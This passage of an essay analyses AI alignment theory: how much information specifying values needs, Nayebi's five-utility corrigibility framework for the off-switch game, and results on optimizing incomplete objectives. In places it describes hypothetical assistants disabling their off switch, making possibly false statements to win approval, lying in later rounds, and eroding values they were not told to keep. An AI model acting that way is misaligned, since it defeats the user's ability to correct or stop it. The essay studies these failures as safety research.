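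It also doesn't show how much different people's values have in common. The personalization methods described earlier adapt to a new user after about ten comparisons, which suggests that preferences about a language model's responses overlap a good deal, but deeper moral disagreements may have less structure.

### What pretraining supplies

Nayebi and one of his readers disagreed about whether a model that has learned about people's values from text needs only a short pointer to the right ones. Nayebi replied that a pointer doesn't avoid the bound, which is correct if the text contains no information about which values are right. A million independent five-bit values have 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ equally likely combinations, and a pointer to one of them takes five million bits, as many as listing the values themselves. But if reading the text leaves only 1,000 combinations plausible, the pointer takes about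 ten bits. Proposition 1 doesn't show which case is closer to reality.

The reader's figure of 10¹⁵ bits doesn't establish it either, because that figure measures the size of the text. Most of the text is about grammar, facts and other matters, and much of it is repetitive. The relevant quantity is how much the text reduces uncertainty about values, and that could be enough even if it is a small share of the total.

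*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures something like the length of a pointer. It defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given performance, then estimates how short that program can be when it can use a pretrained model. For mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, programs of a few kilobytes were enough for strong performance. This often took megabytes or gigabytes after pretraining alone, but could take less than a kilobyte after further training.

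These results partly support both sides. Once a model has the relevant abilities, directing it to a task can take very little information. But the shortest programs depended on the further training, which for language models usually includes human-written examples or ratings. People had therefore already supplied some of the needed information. The tasks also didn't test values. A model that solves mathematical problems after a kilobyte of instructions may need much more information to learn when a particular user would share a medical record.

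Text describes the values of cruel people as well as kind ones, and a model can learn to predict both, so someone still has to choose which values it should act on. That choice may take few bits to specify, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that observed behaviour alone can't determine it. A mistake in a short pointer can also do more damage than one wrong answer in a long list, because it may affect every value at once.

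### Five utilities in order of priority

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a universal target of the kind he recommends. An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Soares and colleagues set out five requirements for corrigibility in 2015: the system shuts down when asked, doesn't prevent people from asking, doesn't try to cause its own shutdown, builds only successors that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursues its normal goal.

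Nayebi models this as a game. The office assistant sees part of the situation and may send the user a message. It then has three options: act at once and disable the off switch, propose an action and wait, or shut itself down. If it waits, the user approves the action or switches the assistant off. The assistant's choice is determined by five utilities, listed here with one possible set of weights.

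| Utility | Score | Example weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting alone or shutting itself down | 7 |
| Switch access | 0, minus any change in the predicted chance that the off switch works | 5 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | 4 |
| Low impact | 0, minus the average change in a set of auxiliary utilities | 3 |
| Task | Between −B and B | 1 |

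The auxiliary utilities represent things the assistant should leave as they are, such as the power supply. Nayebi calls the ranking lexicographic, which normally means that no gain on a lower priority can make up for any loss on a higher one. What the assistant actually maximizes is a weighted sum, with gaps between the weights α₁ to α₅ that are meant to have the same effect:

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅, α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅, α₄ > 2Bα₅/c,

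where c is the smallest impact penalty above zero. The example weights satisfy these conditions for B = c = 1.

The proof that the assistant waits compares the best result of acting alone with the worst result of waiting. If the assistant acts alone, it loses 7 points for deference and gains at most 4 for truthfulness and 1 for the task, so its total is at most −2. If it waits, it gains 7 points for deference and loses at most 4 for truthfulness, 3 for impact and 1 for the task, so its total is at least −1. Waiting therefore always scores higher.

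Corrigibility doesn't guarantee good results. In one of Nayebi's examples, a perfectly corrigible assistant still does harm because every action has a utility of −2, shutting down has a utility of −1, and the user approves everything. To guarantee that the expected task utility isn't negative, Nayebi assumes that shutting down is at least harmless on average and that the user switches the assistant off whenever its action looks worse than shutdown.

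The user's other values enter through that second assumption. The assistant can wait for approval without knowing them, but the user has to apply them every time it proposes an action. An assistant that takes 1,000 actions a day therefore needs 1,000 approvals, however many values the user has. If the assistant had a good task utility, the user could approve most proposals without changes. Nayebi suggests using an ordinary reward learned from human feedback as the task utility. Learning that reward raises all the questions about many values again, although mistakes in it should do less harm when a user checks each action.

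The 2025 abstract of Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* describes its framework as the first implementable one for corrigibility. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, had already designed a safety layer that adds corrigibility to utility-maximizing agents, with simulations and with proofs for a large set of "non-hostile universes". The 2026 workshop version of Nayebi's paper narrows the claim to the first complete formal solution in the off-switch game.

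### Strict priorities under uncertainty

Another reader doubted that strict priorities can work for an agent that maximizes expected utility. The second priority matters only when two actions are exactly tied on the first. Under uncertainty, almost every action slightly changes the expected score on the first priority, so ties are rare and the agent ignores the lower priorities.

Nayebi answered that the four safety utilities each test a single step, and only the task requires looking far ahead. For example, the assistant satisfies deference by waiting, whatever happens later. The reader accepted that the formal model works this way but expected it to be hard to build an AI system that is short-sighted about exactly these four utilities.

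The reply works for deference, which depends only on the assistant's own move, but not for truthfulness, because the assistant may not know whether a statement is true. Suppose it is 99% sure that a relative is the user's legal guardian, and the user will approve sending a medical record only if the assistant says so outright. Sending the record scores 1 if the relative is a guardian and −1 otherwise, and not sending it scores 0. With the example weights and no difference in impact, making the statement is worth 4 × 0.98 + 0.98 = 4.9 points on truthfulness and the task, while staying silent is worth 4, so the assistant makes the statement despite a 1% chance that it is false.

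According to Nayebi's Theorem 1, this can't happen, because every message from an optimal assistant is true. His proof replaces false statements with true ones and leaves the rest unchanged, but an assistant can't do this if it can't tell which statements are false. A truthfulness weight above 49 would prevent the statement in this example, but if the assistant were 99.9% sure, the weight would have to be above 499. No finite weight covers every case, and giving truthfulness strict priority would limit the assistant to statements it is certain of. The assistant could often avoid the problem by reporting its evidence, such as a court document that names the guardian, provided the user accepts that as grounds for approval.

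Nayebi extends his guarantee to many rounds by adding up all five utilities over time, with a discount factor γ. The gap between a safe and an unsafe action in one round must then exceed anything that later rounds could contribute. According to his appendix, suitable weights exist if γ is below 1/3 at best, but that calculation raises one weight at a time. All his conditions together, including the order of the weights, require γ to be below 1/11, so a reward one step ahead counts for less than a tenth of an immediate one. For larger γ, he suggests limiting the size of rewards. But limiting all rewards equally also shrinks the gap between safe and unsafe actions, so γ would still have to be below 1/2.

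Such steep discounting also weakens the guarantee when the assistant plans imperfectly. With γ = 1/11, a lie in the tenth round counts about two billion times less than the same lie in the first, so a planner that is very slightly suboptimal overall could lie in every late round. Nayebi's bound on the probability of failure is proportional to the errors in planning and in the learned utilities, but with this discounting it also includes a factor of at least 2.6 billion over ten rounds.

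The single-round version is more useful. With the example weights, the assistant fails at most 12% of the time if the planner falls short by 0.01 and the learned total utility is never off by more than 0.01. The second condition is demanding because the theorem requires a small error in every possible situation, while the abstract describes the learned utilities as having a small mean-squared error, which is an average. A model can have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong about rare requests. The difficulty of covering rare states, which led Nayebi to recommend targeted oversight, therefore applies to his five utilities too.

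He suggests ways to measure each utility in current language models, such as factual-accuracy tests for truthfulness, but leaves open whether the whole ranking would work in practice with an acceptable failure rate.

### What happens to the values left out

A short list can also cause harm by leaving values out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about M attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only J of them. Resources are limited, so the robot can't increase every attribute at once.

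Suppose speed x and privacy y can't add up to more than 0, and the user's utility is −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ. An assistant whose objective includes only speed starts at x = −1 and y = 1, where the utility is −3.1. As the assistant trades privacy for speed, the utility first rises to −2 at x = y = 0, then falls back to −3.1 at x = 1 and to −148 at x = 5. The assistant continues because its own objective is still rising.

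Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing any fixed, incomplete objective eventually drives utility below any given level under two conditions. First, for every level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility must form a compact set. Loosely, this means that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or bad. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. The first condition holds, for example, if the utility gained per unit of resources falls toward zero as each attribute grows, provided that utility and resource use both add up across attributes and the resources needed to increase an attribute by one unit never approach zero.

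The second condition helps explain when a short, context-specific list is safe. A coding agent confined to a test environment can't do much to harm the user's privacy or health, so leaving them off the list does little harm. The same list could be dangerous for an agent with access to the user's email and bank account. If scores have a minimum of 0, as in Nayebi's framework, the loss can't grow without limit. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the robot settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum.

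One proposed remedy is for the robot to keep every omitted attribute at its current level, so that any gain on its objective is a real gain for the person. This is hard to do when the omitted attributes are many and partly unknown. The other is for the person to update the objective regularly, always listing the attributes that currently bring the most utility per unit of resources. This guarantees improvement for a while, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react.

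Combining the remedies leads to the best possible state if utility is concave and the resource constraint is convex. At each step, the person lists only two attributes, those that currently bring the most and the least utility per unit of resources. The robot keeps all the others fixed. A list of two is therefore enough for any number of values, but the person has to keep track of all M attributes to know which two to list.

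Nayebi's list includes versions of both remedies, since the user approves each action and the low-impact utility penalizes side effects. This makes it much safer than an ordinary short list of goals. But the low-impact utility protects only what its auxiliary utilities measure. When a reader asked whether the list should also include not killing everyone, Nayebi replied that this could be one of the auxiliary utilities. The workshop version adds another, which penalizes changes to the assistant's own values.

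Each addition makes the list of five longer in practice. The penalty is an average, so with 100 auxiliaries, completely destroying what one of them measures adds at most 0.01 to the penalty. If B = 1, the low-impact weight must then be more than 200 times the task weight. Protecting M values in this way can take M auxiliaries, or far fewer if the values depend on the same few things, such as people being alive and able to intervene.
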